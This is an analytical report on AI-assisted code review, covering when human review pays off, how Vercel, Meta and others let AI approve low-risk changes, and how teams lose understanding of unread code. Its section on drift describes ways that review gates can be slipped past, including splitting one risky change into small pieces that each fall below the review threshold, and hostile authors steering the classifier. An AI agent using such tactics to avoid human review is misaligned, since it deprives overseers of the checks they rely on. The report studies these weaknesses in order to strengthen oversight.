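An AI can pick out many changes that seldom cause trouble, and Vercel, Meta and several smaller companies already merge such changes without a person reading them first. None of them has randomly assigned low-risk changes to human review to measure what it would add. Where one fault could be very expensive, a classifier that is right more than 90 percent of the time may still not be good enough.

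### When is a human review worth its cost?

Suppose an AI reviewer has already examined a change. Sending it to a person as well is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains a defect the AI missed, r is the chance that a person would catch that defect, L is the loss if it reaches users, and c is the cost of the review. The left-hand side is the loss that a human review prevents on average.

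A human review might cost $50 and catch 30 percent of the defects the AI missed. If such a defect would cost the team $5,000, the team should ask for human review when p, the probability that a change contains one, is above 50 ÷ (0.3 × 5,000), or 3.3 percent. If the loss would be $500,000, the threshold falls to 0.033 percent, or one change in 3,000. The table gives the threshold for several losses, with people catching either 30 percent or 5 percent of the defects the AI missed.

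| Loss from the defect | Threshold if a person catches 30% | Threshold if a person catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 33% | Never worthwhile |
| $5,000 | 3.3% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 0.33% | 2% |
| $500,000 | 0.033% | 0.2% |

The online bookshop could therefore leave the colour of a button to the AI, since a wrong colour would do too little harm to justify a review. It should have a person read changes to its payment code, even those that are almost certainly fine.

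Teams can't look up r. It was 36 percent for the known bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed, but the true figure could be much lower. It also varies from change to change, and a reviewer who can't see the fault in the diff won't prevent the loss, however large it is.

The cost c should include the delay to this change and to the others waiting behind it. The rule counts only the defects a review stops, so it undervalues reviews that teach someone how the code works.

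Most systems that sort changes estimate only part of the risk. A label such as "payments" is mostly a guess about how bad a fault would be, not how likely one is.

### How Vercel sorts its changes

In a trial that Vercel described in April 2026, a classifier decided which pull requests to the company's largest codebase needed a person's approval. The classifier uses Google's Gemini model to read each pull request's diff, title and description and label it high or low risk. The codebase contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, customer dashboards and internal tools. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which needed a person's approval before the trial.

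The high-risk label covers authentication, payments, security, data integrity and infrastructure. The low-risk label covers visual changes, documentation, tests, reorganised code and features that are still switched off. The model has to copy out the relevant lines of the diff, then explain its reasoning, then give the label. Because a language model writes its answer in order, it has to set down some evidence before it chooses a label. If it finds no evidence of risk, it chooses low. Each assessment costs about five cents.

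Two fixed rules override Vercel's classifier. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always treated as high risk, and any change to files with a code owner needs human review. A hostile author may try to influence the classifier, so Vercel never lets it approve changes from untrusted authors.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the classifier only labelled pull requests, and the team spent about three weeks rewriting its instructions until the labels matched the team's view of the risk closely enough. Next, an agent posted the label and the reasons on every pull request, with a link for engineers to report mistakes. In the last phase the agent began approving low-risk changes, while high-risk ones still needed human review. Authors could still ask a colleague to review a low-risk change.

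Before the trial, Vercel set conditions for stopping it: a revert rate above 5.1 percent (three times the usual 1.7 percent), more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or a team turning against the idea. Setting limits in advance was good practice, but these would catch only large problems. Vercel reverts only about 0.2 percent of low-risk changes, so that rate could have risen tenfold without reaching the limit. The rollback limit was also supposed to be three times the usual rate, which implies a usual rate of 2.4 a week, but Vercel elsewhere gives the earlier rate as 2.8.

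The trial never reached any of the limits, and Vercel made the system permanent. It reports that an agent now merges 58 percent of pull requests without a human reviewer, and that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The median time was half an hour for pull requests that skipped review and 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. Vercel reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway and none of the 671 that skipped review. Rollbacks fell to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to a change the agent had approved.

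The 58 percent doesn't quite fit the other figures. The 671 changes that skipped human review are 57 percent of the 1,184 low-risk ones, and people reviewed all the high-risk ones, so the share of all pull requests that skipped review must have been lower than 57 percent. The 58 percent may come from a later period or a different count.

### Did skipping review let faults through?

Vercel correctly concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but its trial was unlikely to detect one. Both reverts among the 1,184 low-risk changes were in the reviewed group, which would happen about 19 percent of the time if reverts fell at random. By Vercel's calculation, the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6 percent, compared with the 0.39 percent observed for reviewed ones.

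Vercel also didn't choose at random which low-risk changes people reviewed. Authors could ask for a review, and they probably did so more often when they were unsure of their work, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier from the start. About 150 of the voluntary reviews (30%) had comments, and some of those comments may have prevented a revert.

Reverts are a weak measure of defects, and Vercel doesn't say how long it followed each change before counting it as safe.

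Still, the result is reassuring for defects that cost little. If 0.6 percent of the unreviewed changes did contain a defect, each human review cost $50, and a reviewer had a 30 percent chance of catching the defect, then reviewing every change would save money only if the average defect cost more than about $28,000, and few styling or documentation mistakes cost that much.

The classifier's own mistakes are more worrying. It labels 93 percent of data-integrity changes and 92 percent of security changes as high risk, so it misses 7 to 8 percent of the changes where a fault could do the most damage. If the codebase received 20 security changes a week, one or two would be labeled low risk. Vercel doesn't give the real number, and the rule about code owners presumably catches some of the mislabeled changes. Vercel tuned the classifier to favor the high-risk label, since applying it wrongly only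 leads to an unnecessary review.

The model chooses low when it finds no evidence, so it can miss faults that consist of missing code. The bookshop's invoice page had no check on whose invoice it was showing. The diff therefore has no line about permissions for the model to quote, and the change might look like a visual one.

One change did cause an incident during the trial. It altered how the site redirects visitors, the classifier labelled it high risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. Vercel says the classifier caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. That is fair, but the classifier had only recognised a risky kind of change, which is much easier than finding the fault in it. Flagging a change for human review doesn't help if the reviewer can't find the fault.

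### Do people read the remaining changes more closely?

The case for sorting changes depends largely on how reviewers use the time they save. At Vercel, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent.

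Reviewers may have read more carefully, or they may have mentioned security just because the agent had begun to post a warning on every high-risk change. The share of high-risk changes that people approved hastily fell only slightly, from 12.4 to 11.9 percent.

Assembled, another software company, had a similar experience with waiting times. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after the company's engineers adopted coding agents. The company then let an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes, and the number of merged pull requests reached 2.4 times its level before agents. Merges of large pull requests rose 3.5 times, even though the AI generally didn't approve those. Queueing theory would predict this if small changes had been holding up the large ones, but the increase doesn't show whether people read the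 large ones properly.

At Customer.io, which sells marketing software, risky changes seem to have become slower since an AI began approving some changes. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that changes took a median of 3.5 hours before the system existed. With the system, AI-approved changes took a median of 33 minutes, and those the AI passed on to people took about a day. Comparing that day with the earlier 3.5 hours overstates any slowdown, because the earlier figure includes easy changes and the later one does not.

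Companies differ in how much they leave to the AI. Intercom says that agents drive over 93 percent of its pull requests but only about 19 percent merge on an AI's approval alone. According to *Can software factories actually work?* by PostHog, which makes analytics software for developers, agents write about 70 percent of the company's pull requests, and people still skim at least 80 percent of those.

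These accounts don't independently confirm each other. The backup company Rewind, for example, lets an AI be the only reviewer for a limited set of low-risk changes, and its *Review is the bottleneck now* credits Intercom and another company with publishing the method first. A company whose trial went badly is also less likely to write about it.

### Handing over one part of the code at a time

Anthropic's Claude Code team decides which changes need human review mainly by where they are in the code, according to an interview published in July with two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). An AI reviewer examines every pull request. A code owner must also read and approve the most critical changes to the core of the product, which includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives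 its model. Some changes to the outer layers get only the AI review.

Wu said the team took more than six months to get there. At first, people reviewed everything. The team stopped requiring human review for certain files once it saw that the AI was catching all the issues in changes to them. After an incident, the team looks at the pull requests that caused it, works out how the AI reviewer could have caught the fault, and adds those pull requests to an evaluation set. Every later version of the reviewer has to do at least as well on that set.

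This approach comes closer than Vercel's to measuring r. If people and the AI review the same changes for months and people never find anything the AI missed, further human review of those files is probably worth little. Vercel's labels only reflect what the team thinks is risky.

The interview doesn't give a count for "all the issues," though, and there may not be many. A reviewer that misses 14 percent of the issues people find would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching 20 in a row. People who see the AI's comments before they read the code may also look less carefully for other issues. Both AI and human reviewers miss some faults, as Anthropic found when it looked back at past incidents.

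The evaluation set partly addresses that, since it consists of faults that got past every check. It helps the team keep the reviewer from getting worse at catching those faults, but it is less informative about new ones, especially after engineers have adjusted the reviewer to pass it.

### Learning risk from past incidents

Meta has published the most research on predicting which changes will cause trouble. The research began with code freezes, when the company stopped most changes from merging during periods such as the Black Friday sales. Experts once chose which files to freeze, but they had to keep updating their lists, and the freezes also blocked harmless edits to those files. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the Diff Risk Score, which Meta built to block only the riskiest changes.

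The older version was a statistical formula based on about a dozen facts about a change, such as how many files it touched, how well the author knew them, and whether the code belonged to a critical service. It couldn't read the code, so it might flag a change that only added a comment to a file with a bad history.

The newer version is a language model that Meta trained further on past changes, each marked 1 if it had caused a severe incident and 0 if it hadn't. The risk score for a new change is the probability the model assigns to a mark of 1. Abreu and colleagues tested both versions on past changes. The last column below is the older model's results multiplied by the improvement the researchers report.

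| Share of changes blocked, riskiest first | Severe incidents caught by the formula | Severe incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

Blocking 5, 10 or 50 percent of changes at random would catch the same percentages of severe incidents, so the score is useful. But even the better model would leave about 11 percent of the severe incidents in the half of changes it scores as safer. Meta (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, the score let it merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on its running products. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studies a risk model for managing changes during live broadcasts at Amazon's Prime Video.

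Meta's freezes also show that L depends on timing. Meta blocked the riskiest 5 percent of changes at weekends because fewer engineers were available to repair a fault. Even a low-risk change may be slightly riskier when merged late in the evening or at a weekend. At Vercel, however, merging shifted toward evenings after AI approval began, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points.

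Meta now uses the risk score to let some changes merge without a human reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. A change written by an AI agent has to pass several checks. Fixed rules first exclude open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law. The risk score must then be low enough. Finally, an AI reviewer has to put every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. An approved change then waits for a while so that a person can still reject it.

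RADAR also considers where the change came from. Many of Meta's agents work from runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for one kind of task. A runbook's changes can merge without human review only if, over the past 60 days, the runbook has had no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge it by. Each runbook has a daily limit, and Meta permanently bars some that have caused incidents. Changes that people wrote face a stricter limit on the score, and only the safest 5 percent qualify by default.

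Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But RADAR picks the safest changes, which would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them, so these rates don't prove that the AI reviews better than people do. In the 2024 results, choosing the safer half of changes would alone have given an incident rate five to eight times lower than the riskier half's. RADAR also concentrates on routine work. Its rates cover all the changes it reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge itself, some of which may never have been merged.

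Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. They also relaxed the limit on the risk score during the rollout, from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50, and write that safety didn't suffer. But readers can't check this, because they give only one overall incident rate rather than one for each period. They also claim that median time to close fell by "over 330%", which can't be right, since a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

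The most useful detail for the decision rule is in a footnote. Experts at Meta examined every incident caused by RADAR-reviewed changes and appear to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, r was close to zero for these faults, and human review would have cost money without preventing any of the incidents. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and the experts work for Meta. But faults usually seem more obvious in hindsight, which should have made the experts more likely to say that a reviewer would have noticed them.

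*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta that gave the riskiest changes more human attention. The trial covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 percent over five weeks. Half followed the normal process. For the other half, Meta's review tool assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

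The extra attention led to 6 percent more comments, and authors abandoned 13 percent more of the changes. Changes took less than half a percent longer. This is good evidence that reviewers respond to a risk label, with little loss of speed. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't report incidents, so it's unclear whether reviewers caught more faults.

### Is a change that takes effort to review also a risky one?

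Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much work a change will cause its reviewers, which is closer to estimating c than p. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, they used 33,707 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They tried to predict which ones would be in the top fifth by total reviews and comments, using only what was known when the agent opened each pull request.

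Given two pull requests from a later period, one high-effort and one ordinary, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96 percent of the time. For projects it had never seen, it did so 83 percent of the time. A team that read only the fifth of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would cover 69 percent of those that turned out to need the most effort.

Most of that success comes from the size of the pull request. Ranking later pull requests by the number of changed lines alone was right 93 percent of the time, but only 65 percent of the time for new projects. The agent's description of its work was almost useless for prediction. Dao and colleagues found that the high-effort pull requests their model missed included small changes that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's subjective feedback.

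*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results from the same dataset. Its models explained only 20 percent of the variation in the number of comments and 12 percent in time to merge. Predicting an exact number is harder than picking out the top fifth, and time to merge depends on who is free.

Models appeared to do better at predicting whether a project would merge a pull request, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.958. But always guessing "merged" scored 0.957, because projects had merged most of the pull requests. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the best model ranked the merged one higher only 68 percent of the time. Some rejected pull requests had clear titles and small diffs, and reviewers found only later that the code did the wrong thing. Pansuriya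 and colleagues recommend using such models only for advice.

A small change can be riskier than a large one. Renaming a function in 80 files takes a long time to review but is hard to get wrong, since the program won't compile if one file is missed. Changing the bookshop's tax rate from 20 to 2 takes one keystroke, and the program still compiles. If a team sends only large changes to human reviewers, they will read the renaming but won't see the tax change.

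Having people review everything an agent wrote isn't a solution either, because at a company like Intercom that would be nearly every change. The practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* wanted changes to have a limited scope, evidence suited to the risk, and a person who would look after the code once it had merged. They didn't reject changes simply because AI had written them. A classifier could check some of these criteria, for example by checking whether a change to the payment code comes with a test of a failed payment.

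### How the sorting goes wrong over time

A classifier that works well today can get worse even if the team using it doesn't change it, which engineers call drift. Code changes may lead a low-risk internal tool to start handling customers' addresses. The author agents may switch to a new model that makes different mistakes from the ones the classifier learned from. The company that supplies the classifier's own model may also replace that model.

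Dao and colleagues therefore advise teams to monitor such a model and retrain it regularly. The Claude Code team runs its whole evaluation set before it adopts a new model for review. The software company Ona has let an agent approve low-risk changes since March 2026. Benjamin Stark writes that swapping the AI model counts as a material change to Ona's policy. Changes to the criteria or the agent's instructions need a named executive's approval. Meta's 60-day record offers some automatic protection, since a runbook that starts causing incidents no longer qualifies.

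The corrections a classifier receives can also bias it toward low-risk labels. At Vercel, an engineer whose harmless change is labeled high-risk has to wait for a reviewer and so has a reason to click "Incorrect?". A dangerous change labeled low-risk typically merges within half an hour, perhaps without anyone ever looking at the label. If the team learns mainly from complaints, it will hear much more about unnecessary reviews than about missing ones.

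Authors also adapt to extra scrutiny. In Meta's randomised trial, it led to 9.56 percent more changes whose final version scored below the high-risk limit. Paraspatki and colleagues take this as a sign that authors made their changes safer, which may well be right. But lowering the score also let authors avoid the extra reviewer, and they could do that without lowering the risk. The trial can't show which happened, because it used the same score to select the changes and to judge the improvement.

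Splitting a change is the simplest example. Suppose a change has a 10 percent chance of containing a $5,000 defect that the AI missed. At r = 0.3, a human review prevents an average loss of $150, which is more than its $50 cost. If an agent submits the same work in ten pieces, each with a 1 percent chance of a defect, reviewing any one piece prevents an average loss of only $15. No piece reaches the $50 threshold, so no human reviews any of them, although the total risk is the same.

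Small changes are usually good practice, so a team shouldn't discourage them. This example is wrong partly because it assumes that each piece costs as much to review as the whole change. If reading a tenth of the change costs $5, each piece is worth reading after all.

But some faults appear only when changes are combined. One pull request at the bookshop might add an unused function that issues refunds, and another a week later might add a button that calls it. A classifier that sees them separately could label the first a switched-off feature and the second a visual change. To avoid this, a team can have the classifier score together all the changes for one task, or all the changes to one part of the code since a person last read it.

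### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to find out what a classifier misses is to pick some of the changes it rated low-risk at random and have people read them closely. Vercel's voluntary reviews don't do this because developers chose which of their changes to have reviewed. People can read the sampled changes after they merge, so the audit doesn't delay anyone. They shouldn't see the AI's conclusions first.

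An audit also makes the decision rule easier to apply. The share of audited changes in which people find a defect that the AI missed is an estimate of p × r, so the team can compare that share with c ÷ L without estimating p and r separately. For a $50 review and a $5,000 loss, the threshold is 1 percent.

If people read n changes and find no defects, the true share of defective changes is probably below 3 ÷ n (with 95 percent confidence). After 300 changes without a defect, that limit is 1 percent, so if a defect costs $5,000, the expected loss is probably below $50 per change. If a human review also costs $50, that result would justify leaving such changes to the AI. The audit would cost $15,000, and the team could repeat it when it adopts a new model. If people found several defects, the team would know which kinds of change to start reading again.

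Audits work much less well for expensive faults. With a $500,000 loss, the threshold is 0.01 percent, and the team would have to read 30,000 changes without finding a defect, at a cost of $1.5 million. Vercel's engineers would need more than a year to read that many, even if they read every pull request in their largest codebase, and by then the code, the author agents and the classifier would all have changed. A team can't realistically gather enough evidence to let a classifier decide which changes to its payment code need human review, so a fixed rule that a person must read them all makes more sense.

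## What do people lose when they stop reading their own code?

People who stop reading their own code lose some of the knowledge they need to repair or change it later. In experiments, people find faults much more slowly in code they have never seen, and those who let an AI do the work usually learn less from it. People disagree about whether a team can recover this knowledge when it needs it, for example by asking an agent.

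### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He borrowed this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. Naur thought that a team that lost its theory of a program couldn't get it back from the code.

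According to Naur, programmers who have the theory know how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is the way it is. They can also see when a new demand resembles something the program already does. Suppose the online bookshop wants to sell gift subscriptions. A programmer who knows the code well may notice that a subscription is much like a series of pre-orders, which the shop already handles. Someone who misses this may build a second mechanism. Both versions work, but having two mechanisms makes the next change harder. Naur believed nobody could reduce such judgments to rules, any more than they could write rules for recognising a face.

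His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, even though the documentation described a better way. The first group saw the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

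Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to write a new program instead. Two case histories can't support a conclusion that strong, and he was writing when only people could read and explain code. His argument that rules can't capture a theory doesn't settle whether a language model could have one, since a model learns from examples. By Ryle's test, an agent that can explain and defend a piece of code has at least part of the code's theory. But an agent that starts a new session may know only what someone wrote down, which Naur's second group also had.

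### Two names for the gap

Both current names for this loss build on "technical debt", Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that shipping immature code causes later. Jason Gorman coined "comprehension debt" in 2025, according to thenote.app's *Comprehension debt*, and Osmani popularised it in March 2026. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) argues that this gap between the code and people's understanding of it is harder to notice than technical debt, because the code looks clean and the tests pass.

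"Cognitive debt" first described individuals. Kosmyna and colleagues used it in a 2025 study of 54 people writing essays, in which those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, helped establish the term in software, where she said it was already gaining traction, with a post on 9 February. She uses it to mean a team's loss of shared understanding. One of her student teams was building a product quickly, but by the seventh or eighth week it could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Student projects also got stuck before AI, so this example illustrates the idea but is weaker evidence that AI is to blame.

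Osmani counts all code that nobody understands as debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) instead defines debt by comparing the understanding a team has with the understanding its present or future work requires. By that definition, a module that nobody has read may add no debt for years, as long as nobody has to repair or change it.

### A failure at two in the morning

Suppose the bookshop's website starts showing popular books as out of stock at two in the morning, although the warehouse has plenty. The shop hasn't released any code for days, so a rollback won't help. The fault seems to be in the module that reserves a copy of a book while the customer pays. An agent wrote that module in the spring, an AI reviewer approved it, and no person has ever read it.

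The engineer on call asks an agent to investigate. The agent reads the code and the logs and reports that a clean-up job stopped at midnight. The job is supposed to release books that customers reserved but never paid for. The agent proposes deleting every reservation more than 15 minutes old. The engineer tries this on a copy of the system and the books come back into stock, so the agent seems to be right about the cause.

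But the shop also accepts bank transfers, which can take two days, and the module is meant to hold those customers' copies until the money arrives. If she deletes every old reservation, the shop will sell those copies to other people. Her test didn't include a bank transfer because she didn't know it mattered. A colleague who had read the module might have remembered the exception. The agent might also have found it if she had asked whether any reservation should last longer than 15 minutes, but she had no reason to ask.

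Naur described a similar difference between two groups of programmers working on a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finders had known the system since its design and diagnosed problems almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. Programmers at individual sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

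Osmani (2026) writes in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that Horthy's company had to debug painstakingly by hand to find a fault after nobody had looked at the code for about four months.

### How much less do people understand?

The experiment closest to the engineer's problem measured how well people find faults in code they wrote, code they produced with AI and code they had never seen. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chat model, Qwen3-32B. For a third task, they read only the description. They didn't know a test of their understanding would follow.

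The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The times below are estimates that account for differences between participants and tasks.

| Code | Planted faults found | Time per fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

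The participants also raised more false alarms in the unfamiliar code. About 13 percent of the faults they marked there weren't real, compared with about 3 percent in the code they had produced with AI.

Using AI seems worthwhile here. It cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, and participants then spent only half a minute longer looking for the faults. The larger loss came with code they had never seen, compared with code they had produced with AI. A team that lets agents write, review and approve its code ends up with code it has never seen.

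Participants were tested on single methods they had just finished, and some expected the difference to grow in larger programs. The AI was also weak enough that they had to stay involved. When Oertel and colleagues gave it only the description of one of the tasks, its first attempt failed every time. People who use a current agent may have to think much less about the code.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. The agent's users built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions,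 which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

The students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for this difference in starting code, the chatbot group did better.

In this experiment, the seven agent users who accepted its changes file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly on average, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62 percent. The first group had also done better on a quiz before the experiment, so reading the changes may not explain the whole difference. Even the students who went file by file scored below the chatbot group's average. Reviewing code therefore seems to teach people something, but less than writing it does, so a team whose agents write all its code loses some understanding even if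 it keeps human review.

Neither experiment randomly assigned people to read or not read an agent's changes, which would be the direct test of what review teaches.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026), an Anthropic experiment, tested whether people still learn a new skill when AI helps them. The researchers recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week, more than half of whom had at least seven years' coding experience. All had to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library called Trio, which helps a program do several things at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

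The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

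The largest difference was on questions about debugging and the smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. If so, AI help does the most harm to debugging, the skill the bookshop's engineer needs at two in the morning. But the experiment lasted about an hour and tested knowledge of one unfamiliar library, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

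### What teams admit to merging

Many developers already merge code they don't fully understand. In the TestMu survey, published in November 2026, 81 percent of teams said they had done so with AI-generated code, TechRadar reports. This fits the LeadDev survey, in which only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. But the 81 percent figure counts a team that did it once the same as a team that does it every day, and the TestMu survey has no comparable figure for code that colleagues wrote.

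TestMu also found that teams that use one AI model to judge another's code more often ship code they don't understand, at 29 percent compared with 15 percent for other teams. The finding is a correlation from a company that sells testing, and TechRadar gives neither the sample size nor the method. An AI judge may make people feel they needn't read the code, but it is just as plausible that teams adopt AI judges because they have too much AI-written code to read. Only 13 percent of teams had a procedure for incidents caused by AI-generated errors.

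### Did anyone understand the whole program before?

Even before coding agents existed, nobody understood all of a large codebase, and companies have long run modules whose authors left years ago. Storey writes in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that no one person ever had to understand everything, as long as the team shared enough understanding to change the software safely, coordinate and remain accountable.

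Each developer has always understood only part of the code, but the team's combined knowledge can still collapse when those parts shrink. Suppose ten developers each understand a random fifth of the modules. The chance that none of them understands a particular module is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If each understands only a twentieth, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Real knowledge isn't spread at random, but the effect is similar. The engineer on call in the first team can usually phone someone who knows the failing module and can tell her whether the agent's explanation is right, whereas the second team usually has nobody who knows that module.

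This reply does weaken Naur's claim that nobody can recover the theory of a program from its text. Oertel's participants found two-thirds of the faults in code they had never seen, in about four minutes. An engineer can learn an unfamiliar module if it is small and she has time, but she may not have time at two in the morning with customers waiting.

### Can an agent explain the code when someone asks?

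An agent can explain code in minutes, and for simple code that may be enough. Willison gives the example of a feature that fetches data from a database and outputs it in a standard format. A developer can try the feature, make a good guess at how it works and glance at the code to check. For more complicated code, Willison has experimented with asking agents for interactive explanations.

He had agents add whole features to some of his own projects without reviewing the code. It worked surprisingly well, but he lost track of what the projects could do, each new feature became harder to think about, and he could no longer decide with confidence what to build next. He endorses Geoffrey Litt's phrase "Understand to participate", which means that people need to understand enough of the concepts behind the code to keep directing the agent creatively. Without those concepts, they may not know which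 explanation to ask for.

The experiments had different results on how much explanations help. In Shen and Tamkin's study, two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent on the quiz, compared with 39 percent for four who only had it write the code. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 percent on the comprehension questions, the lowest of any group when students were grouped by the kind of prompt they used. They may have asked because they were already lost. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI.

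A person can also fully understand an agent's explanation of the code even though the explanation is wrong. A second agent's agreement is only limited evidence that it is right, since every model that reviewed the faulty Selenium change accepted a wrong account of the code.

The engineer can do better by asking the agent for a prediction that could turn out wrong. If the clean-up job really stopped at midnight, it can't have released any copies since then, and she can check the records for later releases without understanding the module. This is a good way to test an explanation of what went wrong, but it is less useful for finding what is missing from it, such as the bank transfers. To notice an omission like that, she has to know something about the shop or the module that the agent hasn't told her.

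### Is it enough to understand the design?

In the bookshop's case, the engineer needed to know only that some reservations are supposed to last two days, not how any of the code worked. If the team had agreed on a written plan for the module and she had read it, she would have rejected the agent's fix immediately. Osmani recommends this kind of planning partly because a person can read a 200-line plan much faster than 2,000 lines of generated code. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, goes further and advises developers to write the architecture by hand. Willison isn't convinced this is the best remedy, though he agrees that teams need to slow down and think more.

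But someone who knows only the plan can't tell whether the code follows it. Suppose that under the plan, the shop holds a copy until a bank transfer arrives, but the code ends the hold after 24 hours. An agent that relies on the plan will give the wrong explanation, and the engineer will believe it because it matches the plan she knows. The team needs either a test of that rule or someone who has read that part of the code.

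A plan also leaves many decisions open. Osmani points out that two engineers working from the same specification will write programs that behave differently in many small ways. A specification detailed enough to prevent this would be more or less the program itself. Naur similarly argued that someone who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's theory until they also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets. A team's most valuable knowledge is probably its understanding of the design, but people seem to need some contact with the details to judge whether the design still describes the program.

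### Can people who rarely review handle the hard cases?

When teams sort changes by risk, people still review the difficult ones but lose the routine reviews that kept them in practice. Human-factors researchers have studied such "ironies of automation" for decades. Vercel's reviewers now handle less than half as many pull requests as before. They may read each one more closely, but they also see fewer ordinary changes to compare the unusual ones with.

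The available evidence comes from people learning or practising other skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, and then alone again. Participants asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But people who were struggling may have asked more often, so the help may not explain all of the difference.

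Good results produced with AI can hide a lack of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an online programming contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entrants of two international competitions that forbid AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that qualifying for these competitions separates people who used AI to support their practice from people who used it instead of practising, even when both had produced the same work with AI. A company that judges its reviewers by how many changes they approve could similarly struggle to tell who can still find a fault without AI.

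None of this research tested experienced reviewers who had stopped reviewing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find people's unassisted ability stays flat or falls after AI help, depending on how they use the AI. It also notes that these results don't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Experienced reviewers may keep their skill for years, or lose some of it and recover quickly.

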